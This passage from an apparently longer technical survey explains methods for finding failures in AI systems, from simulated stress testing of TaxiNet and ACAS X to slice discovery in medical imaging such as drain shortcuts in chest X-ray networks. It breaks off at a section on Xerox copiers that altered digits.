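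To check, the researchers ran new tests with no clouds, varying only the time of day, and then repeated them with X-Plane's shadows turned off. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Shadows are the best-supported of the three explanations because they changed only the suspected trigger between the two sets of tests. Road engineers can rarely isolate a trigger this way because they can't control the sunlight at a highway split.

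To find out which part of the system was at fault, the team also reran the failed cases using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so all of these failures came from the network misreading the images, not from the steering program.

### Retraining

Fremont and colleagues trained new networks on simulated images, using the same number of images as before.

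| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the searched conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread draws from the same conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on varied images removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but not the failure at the intersection. With extra training images from the intersection, the aircraft rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. The network trained on these extra images had the best overall score, but did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway.

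A more targeted repair made performance worse. The team took the network that scored 82% and trained it further on its old images plus 20% more. When the extra images came from the full range of conditions, its score rose to 85%, but when they all came from the intersection, it fell to 73%. An engineer who fixes one failure region this way therefore has to retest everything else too. Even the best version failed in 14% of runs, far too many for a real aircraft, though Boeing built TaxiNet as a prototype and did not intend to deploy it.

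### Grids, random draws and optimisation

The simplest search is a grid, in which the tester tries every combination of a few values for each condition. Ten values for each of six conditions make a million combinations. At 30 seconds each, they would take almost a year of simulated taxiing, and each further condition would multiply that time by ten. A grid can also skip a narrow region. If the starting points are 200 metres apart, they could all miss a 150-metre stretch around an intersection.

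Random sampling avoids this multiplication, because the chance of hitting a failure region depends only on the number of runs and the region's share of the possible tests. In 4,000 runs, about 300 would start near TaxiNet's intersection, so a tester could hardly miss it. But if a region made up only one millionth of the possible tests, the same number of runs would have a 0.4% chance of hitting it at least once. Evenly spread sampling, which the team used for the shadow test, leaves smaller gaps than random draws, but tiny regions are still hard to find.

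Optimisation uses each result to choose the next test. It needs a score, called robustness, that measures how close a run came to failure. For a rule that the aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, the score is 1.5 minus its greatest distance from the line in metres. A run that strays by 0.5 metres scores 1, one that strays by 1.4 metres scores 0.1, and one that strays by 4 metres scores −2.5. The search then concentrates on conditions similar to those that scored low.

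One such technique, the cross-entropy method, runs a batch of tests, keeps those with the worst results, shifts its sampling toward their conditions and repeats. Fremont and colleagues applied it to the network that scored 82%. After about 1,200 runs, it was placing 79% of its starts in the stretch between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, which is a tenth of the runway's length, even though it had been given no information about the intersection.

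The score can guide the optimiser to a failure region only if it gets worse as the conditions approach that region. If the region has a sharp edge, runs just outside it score as well as any others, so the optimiser can't tell that it is close.

### Estimating how likely failure is

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The simplest estimate of the probability is the share of random runs that fail. Getting its typical error down to 10% takes about 100 failures, which means about 100 million runs if the system fails once in a million.

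Importance sampling reduces the number by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correcting for it. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, give the estimate as an average over *n* runs:

Estimated failure probability = (1/*n*) × the sum of *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 if run *x* fails and 0 if it doesn't, *p*(*x*) is how likely the run's conditions are in real use, and *q*(*x*) is how likely they are in the test.

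Suppose 1% of real runs start near an intersection, but a tester starts half of 1,000 test runs there. If 400 of those 500 runs fail, each failure counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If 5 of the other 500 runs fail, each counts as 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The weighted failures total 17.9, which divided by 1,000 runs gives an estimated failure probability of 1.79%, although 40.5% of the test runs failed.

The correction becomes unreliable if the test rarely samples conditions that are common in real use. The distribution that the cross-entropy search learned for TaxiNet placed about 1% of starts on 70% of the runway. A failure there would get a weight of 70, roughly 550 times that of a failure near the intersection, so one chance failure could greatly change the estimate. If no run failed there, the estimate would be too low, with no sign of the error. The method also depends on *p*, the exposure, which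 engineers often have to guess.

### Adaptive stress testing

Each TaxiNet test run had one weather setting and one starting position, both fixed at the start. In the air, danger often builds up through a series of events, and the number of possible series multiplies with each added event. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method for this problem and tested it on a prototype of ACAS X, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing to replace an older system called TCAS. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or keep their current vertical course when another aircraft comes too close.

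*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and its results in full. The simulator updated two aircraft once a second for up to 50 seconds. Pilots obeyed the first instruction exactly, after a five-second delay, and later ones after three seconds. When they had no instruction, they flew according to a statistical model built from radar records of US airspace. The search counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

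At each step, the search chose a disturbance, such as a pilot beginning to turn or descend. It could have made almost any encounter end badly by choosing absurd manoeuvres, so its reward favoured likely ones:

Total reward = ln *p*(*x*₁) + ln *p*(*x*₂) + … + *R* if the run ends in failure, or − *d* if it doesn't

Here *p*(*xₜ*) is the probability of the disturbance at step *t*, *R* is a fixed bonus, and *d* is the distance between the aircraft at their closest. Among runs that find no failure, the penalty *d* favors those that came closer to one. The bonus has to be large enough that finding a failure takes priority. Among runs that end in failure, only the logarithms affect the ranking, and since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the best run is the most likely path to failure.

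Suppose two ten-step runs both end in a near collision. Every step in the first has a probability of 0.5, so the natural logarithms of its step probabilities add up to −6.9. The second has nine steps with that same probability and one with a probability of 0.0001, so its total is −15.4. The search therefore ranks the first run higher.

Lee and colleagues chose the disturbances using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of possible encounters. At each branch, the program either tries a new disturbance or returns to an earlier one, favouring those that have scored well or that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new branch, it finishes the encounter with random disturbances and uses the total reward to update the scores of the choices that led there. The researchers repeated this 2,000 times for each two-aircraft encounter.

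The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the search could not save the simulation at one moment and return to it later. Instead, it controlled the starting values of the random number generator and recreated any moment by replaying the same values from the beginning. Because the method does not need access to the software's internal state, it can test a neural network in the same way.

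### What the search found in ACAS X

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft ones. It was designed to cause failures and began with aircraft already on dangerous courses, so these figures are not accident rates. In almost six million random encounters based on the same radar model, a later ACAS X prototype had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS.

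In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. ACAS X told the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb, but by the time the pilot obeyed, that aircraft was the lower one, so it climbed toward the other. Some failures happened only when pilots did something they hardly ever do, such as flying against the instruction before obeying it.

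The search's most useful discovery was a fault in how ACAS X handled three aircraft. It coordinated them in pairs, and in rare cases every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. ACAS X then gave all three the same climb rate to follow, so they kept converging without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, so the search had independently found a real design fault. This is good evidence that the failures it found were not all artefacts of the simulator.

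The researchers also compared ACAS X with TCAS, looking for encounters in which only one failed. Out of 2,700 starting situations, they found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS did. Engineers could use the same method to compare a new software release with the old one. It might have been useful for Waymo's August 2025 release, which apparently introduced a new failure.

Ordinary random sampling found no near collisions with the same computing time on a laptop. RTCA, which sets the relevant aviation standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the stress tests were part of the case for certifying it.

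### Finding different failures

A search that rewards failure tends to return to the first one it finds. In the comparison with TCAS, the search produced 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed, but they came from just 10 starting situations.

More recent methods train a neural network to produce many different failures. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use to turn random noise into realistic pictures. They trained it to produce series of sensor errors that make a simulated self-driving car hit another car at an intersection. They had the model generate a batch of error series, trained it on the 10% that came closest to causing a collision, and repeated this until most of the training examples were collisions or near misses.

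The researchers first spent three weeks running random simulations on a computer cluster to learn the real range of failures. Coverage in the table measures how much of that range a method reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Direction of the other car | Random runs that failed | Diffusion samples that failed | Cross-entropy samples that failed | Diffusion coverage | Cross-entropy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
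| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| South | 0.00015% | 21.34% | 0% | 0.80 | None |

In the south, random sampling needed 707 million runs to find 1,028 collisions, while about one in five of the diffusion model's samples caused a collision. The cross-entropy method found none, because it assumes that failures cluster around a single centre and these failures were widely scattered. In the west, though, the diffusion model missed more than half of the variety of failures, which nobody would have known without the three weeks of random runs.

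*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes an attempt to train one model for all four directions. Collisions with cars from the north were so much more common that they dominated the training data, and the model missed the rarer collisions from other directions. The researchers had to train four separate models instead.

Counting failures can hide this problem by making a worse search look better. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a search for failures to detect vehicles in real driving images. Without the steps that enforce variety, 32% of the chosen images were failures, compared with 24% for the full method. But those failures were less spread out (0.48 against 0.78 on the paper's measure), and only 1% of the images were severe failures, compared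 with 3% for the full method.

### When the simulator is wrong

The shadow test shows how much a search depends on its simulator. If X-Plane had not drawn shadows, TaxiNet would have steered steadily through every simulated clear afternoon, and no search method could have found the problem. The ACAS X simulator had no sensor noise, so a search using it could not find failures caused by noise. It also left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, which probably made some sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they are.

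Driving simulators have similar weaknesses. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) notes that images from CARLA, a widely used simulator built like a video game, often look different from real camera images. Scenes reconstructed from recorded drives look better but become less reliable as the car leaves the recorded path. Replayed recordings can also produce "ghost" collisions. *CausalDrive* (2026) reports fewer of these when a neural network generates the surroundings.

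Such networks, called world models, predict what the cameras would record next as the car moves. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes one that generates 45-second scenes from seven camera angles. Xiaomi uses it to test its driving software. *ZYT-World* (2026) reports that its model generates seven views at four frames per second on two graphics processors. That is slow for highway driving, since a car at 65 mph travels about 24 feet between frames.

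World models can go wrong in ways that a game-like simulator does not. *HelloWorld* (2026) explains that the driving software acts on generated images while the world model continues from its own earlier output, so both move steadily away from the recorded data. *RAD-2* (2026) warns that errors accumulate. Searching for dangerous scenes can make this worse, because the search may reward scenes that could never happen. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) therefore cautions that better results on generated dangerous scenes may not reduce real risk.

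A world model used for testing has to reproduce failures accurately, but most of its training data may show successes. *WorldFailBench* (2026) checks robot world models for this by comparing the type and timing of the failures they generate with those in a conventional simulator or on a real robot. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examines models that are insensitive to failure. One retrained model predicted success less often after bad actions, but also after good ones, which shows why repairs are hard to judge.

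Language models can also help decide what to simulate. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Drafted by Large Language Models* (2026), a language model turns a description of a dangerous situation into a formal specification. Other software then checks the specification, works out how each vehicle must move and rejects scenarios that don't match it. Independent checks found 203 of the 204 accepted scenarios valid. The valid scenarios covered 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could represent.

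When the software did not plan the vehicles' movements in a particular order, 41% of the scenarios in which another car cut in became collisions with a car that had not reacted. These would have looked like failures of the driving software, even though it had no chance to respond.

### Checking simulated failures on real hardware

Testers can find out how far to trust a simulator by repeating some of its runs in the real world. Parashar and colleagues used such repeats to correct the simulator's predictions instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. For each group of similar scenarios, they estimated:

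Real risk = average of (*r* − *βs*) over a few scenarios + *β* × average of *s* over many more simulations

Here *s* is the simulated danger score, and *r* is the real score predicted by a model trained on the real tests. The weight *β* grows with the correlation between the two scores. If the simulator is uninformative, *β* falls to zero and the method ignores the simulator.

They tried the method on a four-legged robot that had to follow commanded speeds. After up to 2,000 simulated runs, they ran 30 tests on the robot, choosing 10 at random and 20 with the method. The robot failed about 60% of the tests, compared with 50% for an earlier method. At the most severe level, the figures were 20% and 0%, though these are averages of only two trials.

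In the vehicle-detection test, adding results from a synthetic copy of the images raised the share of failures that the model could predict from 18% to 49%. In a driving test where failures in the two simulations were only weakly correlated (about 0.15), the simulation that needed less computing added little. However, comparing a simulator with real tests can correct it only for the conditions included in the comparison. If the real tests had all taken place in the morning, the comparison would not have revealed TaxiNet's shadow problem.

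### What a search that finds nothing can prove

The search found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues point out that either no near collision was possible from those starting positions or the search missed it.

Random tests that reflect real conditions put an upper limit on the failure rate, as encounters without a failure do on the road. A directed search can't provide this limit because it doesn't choose conditions according to how often they occur in real use. Testers can estimate how many triggers remain unseen from how often they find new ones. They can also test every item on a finite list, but times of day and starting positions vary continuously.

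*SAVER* (2024) describes a statistical check of TaxiNet that needed only 381 samples. The simulated aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline, pointing 10 degrees away, and taxied 100 metres with noise added to its camera images. The check showed that TaxiNet brought the aircraft within 1 metre of the centreline less than 90% of the time. The result applies only to one starting position and one kind of noise.

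Formal verification can prove that a whole range of conditions contains no failures. The software calculates limits on the network's output for every input in a small cell, instead of running the network on individual inputs. It combines these limits with the vehicle's motion to enclose every position the vehicle could reach. If the enclosure contains no unsafe positions, the whole cell is safe. The limits are usually wider than the network's actual range of outputs, so a cell that appears unsafe may be safe, and the software has to divide it or try a tighter calculation.

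This takes so much computation that researchers have had to shrink the problem. In the taxiing version, a small neural network generates camera images of only 8 by 16 grey pixels. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), researchers had already replaced a larger image generator to make this possible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes a taxiing network, whose four inputs describe the aircraft's state and the variation between images.

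Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, combined search and proof to test a simulated car that had to brake for an obstacle. They divided its possible speeds and distances into 10,000 cells. They first ran random tests, which needed little computing and found most of the failures. In the greyscale version, the full procedure took 1,043 hours on graphics processors, found failures in 3,464 cells and proved the other 6,536 safe. The previous best method had left 38% undecided. In a colour version, the procedure decided just over 80% of the cells in 550 hours.

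More accurate networks may be harder to verify. In ten hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with a small network that misjudged distances by 0.384 metres on average. With a larger network that was more than twice as accurate, it proved only 10 safe. The proofs also apply only to generated images, and Akinwande and colleagues have no formal guarantee that these match images from a real camera.

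Watson and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring the network's errors instead of analysing its calculations, so the network's size makes no difference. They record how often it gives each estimate when the aircraft is in each position, then combine these frequencies with the steering program and the aircraft's motion to calculate the chance of straying too far. They keep separate records for bright and dark images because pooling them would make the analysis imprecise. But engineers have to know that light matters before they can separate the images by it. Fremont and colleagues learned this about TaxiNet from thousands of simulated runs.

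## Chest X-rays and the search for hidden groups of errors

Hospitals can't simulate every kind of patient, but they have large archives of real X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) used one such archive to test a neural network that detects collapsed lungs. The network did well overall but much worse on patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Those patients most need a detector, because a collapsed lung can kill if untreated but carries almost no risk once treated.

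### A chest drain as a shortcut

The archive contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1.

The network's AUC was 0.87 for all collapsed lungs, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. With the threshold set so that half the patients without a collapsed lung would get a false alarm, the network missed 1% of the collapsed lungs with a drain and 15% of those without one.

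About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. A hospital that wanted to detect new cases would have needed the figure for cases without drains, which was 0.77.

Training adjusts a network until its answers match the labels, and the network can learn to use any feature of the image that helps, including drains, which nobody taught it to look for. A drain is easy to see on an X-ray, while a small collapse can be so faint that radiologists often miss it. Since most of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a drain, a network could get most of them right by detecting the drain.

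The shortcut may not explain the whole gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that untreated collapses can be hard to see, so a network that ignored drains might also do worse on them. Testing the network on X-rays of patients who still have a drain but whose lungs have re-expanded could separate the two explanations. A network that relies on drains should raise many false alarms on these X-rays.

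Such gaps can be avoided. A later network that can detect up to 124 findings on chest X-rays was not meaningfully worse at detecting collapsed lungs in any of the subgroups its testers examined.

### When the trigger is the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems with very different patients. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from these two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

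The network had probably learned to tell the hospitals apart. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for detecting pneumonia. A network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital from the image was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. When they tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, so that recognising the hospital was no help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

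To check, Zech and colleagues built training sets with equal numbers of patients from both hospitals and varied only the pneumonia rate at each. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the two training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network's score at the training hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

Scanners can have a similar effect. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women in the UK. The system recommended further tests for 10.9% of the women scanned on one Hologic model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. When the researchers later ran it at 12 screening sites, it again flagged too many women, and they had to raise the score needed to flag someone.

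*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where another AI system began flagging several times as many women after an update to the scanners' software. The update had changed the sharpness of the images so slightly that people could hardly see it. The audit of 498 UK mammography systems found seven models, each running between two and seven software versions, so an AI system that works in one clinic may well be given unfamiliar images in the next.

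Image files usually record the scanner and its software version, so an analyst who suspects that either is causing errors can sort the errors by it. The same check wasn't possible for drains because nobody had recorded which patients had them.

### Searching without knowing the feature

A radiologist found the drain problem by looking through the network's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed collapses had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not, to calculate the separate scores. This kind of audit works only if the auditor notices the pattern, and rare patterns are easy to overlook.

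*Slice discovery* means trying to find such groups automatically, without telling the software which feature to look for. A group, or slice, is useful if the system does worse on it than on other data and its members share a feature that a person can recognise. The set of all the network's mistakes isn't a useful slice, because its members have no such feature in common. Left-handed patients do, but the system probably does no worse on them than on other patients.

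Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple method called k-means clustering. They treated each X-ray as a point, defined by the long list of numbers that the network used to represent it internally. The method places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Among the X-rays showing collapsed lungs, one group had many errors and another had few. Drains were present in 17% of the X-rays in the first group and 84% in the second, so a radiologist who compared the two groups would have had a good chance of spotting the difference.

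The same method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The researchers already knew that the network used for these X-rays did much better on images with metal implants, but such images made up almost equal shares of the high-error and low-error groups (29% and 26%).

### How Domino works

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a three-step method. The first step turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that act as coordinates, with similar images close together. Domino does this with a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on images with captions or medical reports. An X-ray and a sentence that describes it therefore end up near each other.

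The second step sorts the images into groups using a mixture model. The model assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that each group has its own region of the space, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. The probability of the data for image *i* is a sum over all groups *j*:

P(image *i*) = sum of P(*j*) × P(*zᵢ* | *j*) × P(*yᵢ* | *j*)ᵞ × P(*ŷᵢ* | *j*)ᵞ

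Here *zᵢ* is the image's embedding, *yᵢ* its true label and *ŷᵢ* the network's prediction. The software starts with rough groups, calculates how likely each image is to belong to each group, uses those probabilities to update the groups, and repeats until the fit stops improving. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to similarity between embeddings.

Suppose the network called an X-ray of a collapsed lung healthy, and the image resembles two groups of X-rays equally. The groups are the same size and both consist mostly of collapsed lungs, but the network called 10% of the first group healthy and 80% of the second. The X-ray is eight times as likely to belong to the second group if γ is 1, and equally likely to belong to either if γ is 0. With a suitable γ, missed collapses that look alike end up in the same group.

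In the third step, Domino describes the group in words. It averages the embeddings of the group's images and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the remainder. Without the subtraction, the best match for a group of X-rays with missed lung collapses might simply be "collapsed lung".

To find out how well this worked, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 tests using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each contained at least one planted slice on which the model did worse, because the slice was rare in the training data, had many wrong labels or lacked a shortcut feature like the drain. Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases,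 depending on the kind of slice.

For shortcut slices in photographs, a much simpler method beat Domino's mixture model. It sorted the images by true label and prediction, so that all the misses formed one group and all the false alarms another. If a network relies on drains, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will have no drain, so the group of misses is close to the slice. A hospital that suspects a shortcut could start by examining the misses.

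Domino needs only a model's predictions, so a hospital can use it on a commercial product without access to the model's internals. But it missed nearly two-thirds of the planted slices, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security.

### Grouping errors by cause

Two X-rays can look alike and still be misread for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore group mistakes by the training examples behind them. Their method, InfEmbed, estimates how the network's error on a test image *b* would change if engineers removed a training image *a* and trained the network again:

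Influence of *a* on *b* ≈ *g*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*b*)

The gradient *g* describes how the error on an image changes with the network's weights, and *H* describes how the gradient itself changes with those weights. Each test image has one influence value for every training image. InfEmbed compresses this list into a shorter one that approximately preserves the influences, then groups the test images with k-means.

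Suppose the network misses two fractures, one in a wrist and one in a hip, because someone labelled a batch of similar fractures "normal" in the training data. Domino would probably put the two X-rays in separate groups because they look different. InfEmbed could put them together, and the training images that most influenced the errors could lead engineers to the bad batch. InfEmbed beat earlier methods on two benchmarks, but it needs the network's weights and training data, which a hospital that buys a commercial product may not have.

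Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, return to resemblance but measure it differently. Their software links each image to its nearest neighbours, then searches for a set of images with large errors and many links among themselves. It chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for each image to maximise:

Sum of *wᵢlᵢ* + *λ* × sum of *wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ*

Here *lᵢ* is the size of the error on image *i*, *qᵢⱼ* is 1 if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i* and 0 otherwise, and *λ* sets how much the links count. The total weight has an upper limit, so the software can't choose every image. Because the links join only neighbours, a slice can follow a long or curved region, like some of the failure regions Bishop found in reactor software.

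On 886 public tests, Yu and colleagues checked how many of the top ten images in each discovered slice belonged to the planted one.

| Kind of planted slice | Domino | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Rare in training | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Many wrong labels | 51.7% | 60.6% |
| Shortcut | 36.2% | 47.4% |

Domino's results are therefore no longer the best, but when the slice came from a shortcut, more than half of the newer method's top-ranked images were still the wrong ones.

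The newer method also works on systems that locate objects, because it needs only the size of each error. In a collection of driving scenes, it found a group of pedestrians on which a detector scored 53.8%, compared with 71.4% for all pedestrians. The images sampled from that group were all taken at night.

Engineers can use slices to fix a network as well as to diagnose it. Some training methods improve a network's performance on its worst group, but they usually require a record of which images belong to which group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) introduces CAPRA, a method for finding such groups in medical images when the records that would define them are incomplete or missing.

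### Why a convincing slice can mislead

Yu and colleagues also tested their method on a network that sorted chest X-rays into ill and healthy patients. The network correctly classified 91.0% of the healthy patients, but only 63.3% of those in the slice the method found. The sampled X-rays from this slice were all taken from the left side. The method chose them partly because the network had got them wrong, so they don't show whether the side view triggers the errors. Testing that would require measuring the network's accuracy on all side views of healthy patients.

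People often draw the wrong conclusion from a slice, according to an experiment in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023). The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs in which a network had tried to detect aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. For each group, they wrote a description of where they thought the network did badly, marked which photographs fitted the description, and rated how hard it was to write.

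Of the 60 groups, 20 came from Domino, 20 from a similar method called PlaneSpot and 20 were random samples of the network's mistakes. Participants didn't know which were which. Three people saw each group, which produced 180 guesses.

The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each guess, and found at least 15 matches for 136 of the guesses. They counted a guess as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that kind of object.

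| Source of the photographs | Correct guesses | Photographs that fitted the guess, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, since the participants guessed right about twice as often as with random mistakes. The difference between PlaneSpot and random mistakes could have been due to chance. Both tools made the groups easier to describe, which may have made wrong guesses more convincing.

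How well a description fitted a slice was almost no guide to whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a slice's 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of slices from the two tools. All three participants gave the same description for only a quarter of these slices, and each gave a different one for 30%.

Suppose a network misses 20% of all giraffes. It also misses 20% of giraffes beside trees, or 100 out of 500 photographs. A tool that looks for similar mistakes could present 20 of those 100 photographs as a slice, and the network would have missed the giraffe in every one. But trees would have nothing to do with the problem, so a company that collected more photographs of giraffes beside trees would be wasting its money.

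### Letting a language model describe the slice

Yu and colleagues gave the participants' task to a language model, ChatGPT. They had found a slice of toxic online comments in which a network recognised only 25.2% as toxic, compared with 61.2% of toxic comments in general. They gave ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten from all toxic comments, and asked for the main difference. ChatGPT described the first ten as historical and ethical discussions that criticised conservatism and defended marginalised groups. The researchers read the slice and agreed that most of its comments were positive about minorities.

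They concluded that the network tends to miss toxic comments that praise minorities. That is plausible, but their check shows only that the description fits the slice, and in the experiment with photographs a good fit was weak evidence that a guess was right. A stronger test would be to collect other toxic comments that praise minorities and count how many the network misses.

Software could do much of this work. Johnson and colleagues used a network that matches images with text to rank photographs by how well they fitted each guess, then confirmed up to 40 matches by hand. A language model could propose five descriptions of a slice for the same procedure to test. Someone should still check a sample of the matches, because the matching network may fail on unusual images.

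Doctors can skip the discovery step for features they already suspect. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tested networks on mammograms and found that they missed more abnormalities where there was architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. The link remained after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Patient groups overlap, so without this adjustment an apparent effect of age may really be an effect of density. *External Testing of a Commercial AI Algorithm for Breast Cancer Detection* (Graham-Knight, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that a commercial product performed well overall, but that its performance differed with architectural distortion, calcification and breast density.

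### How much data a slice needs

All these methods need labelled examples, because software can't identify mistakes without the right answers. The labels can also be wrong. In the collection of bone and joint X-rays, the original labels marked only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease as abnormal. If a network correctly calls an image abnormal but the image is labelled "normal", the software records an error. The errors in a slice may therefore come from bad labels rather than a bad network, and bad labels need a different repair.

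Accuracy on a small slice is hard to measure even with good labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a network that caught 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. It caught only 90% of the subtle ones, but there were just 38 of those, so its true detection rate for subtle fractures could plausibly be between about 76% and 96%.

The problem is worse in screening, where few people have the disease. In the study of Google's mammography system, 2,192 women lived in areas in one band of a deprivation index. The share of cancers the system caught among them could have been anywhere from 10 percentage points below the first human reader's to 24 points above it. Measuring a detection rate of about 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 cancers. About 1.7% of the women in the study had cancer, so finding 250 cancers in a slice containing 1% of women would take a dataset of nearly 1.5 million women.

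*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to mark out the relevant subsets when they compile a test set. This lets them collect extra examples of rare groups from the start, instead of hoping that a random sample contains enough.

### False finds

Software that examines many groups will find some with high error rates by luck, as happens with hot spots on a map. Suppose a network misreads 10% of all X-rays, and an analyst randomly divides 10,000 of them into 200 groups of 50. The groups average 5 errors, but each has about a 2.5% chance of having 10 or more, so the analyst can expect about five groups with at least double the usual error rate purely by chance. Slice discovery makes this worse because it uses the errors to form the groups.

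A model's accuracy can differ between subgroups by chance, and shuffling the subgroup labels shows by how much. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network to sort everyday photographs into 20 classes, each made up of five subclasses, and compared its accuracy across the subclasses. When they shuffled the subclass labels within each class, the variance in accuracy fell by 66% on average. Most of the variation was therefore real, but chance alone could produce about a third of it.

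The best protection is to confirm each slice on fresh data. The analyst writes down the slice's description, collects 50 new X-rays that match it, and counts the errors again. Each of the five lucky groups has only a 2.5% chance of reaching 10 errors a second time, so probably none would. A real slice with a 30% error rate would have about a 96% chance of reaching 10 again.

The new X-rays should also come from new patients. The archive averages between three and four images per patient, so a slice built around a few unusual people could pass a test on other images of the same people. X-rays from a second hospital are even better, because they can show whether the trigger is the drain itself or something about the first hospital.

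## Documents whose layout is always misread

Companies use AI to read invoices, forms and contracts, whose layouts repeat much more exactly than X-rays do. If a system misreads a layout, it can make the same error on every page that uses that layout. In one early case, the machines that misreported documents did not use AI.

### Digits that changed in the photocopier

In July 2013, David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office copier, and the copy showed the wrong areas for some rooms. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, Kriesel recalls that it labelled one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reports that one figure had changed from 21.11 to 14.13. Kriesel had switched off text recognition, so the copier was only storing an image of the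 page.

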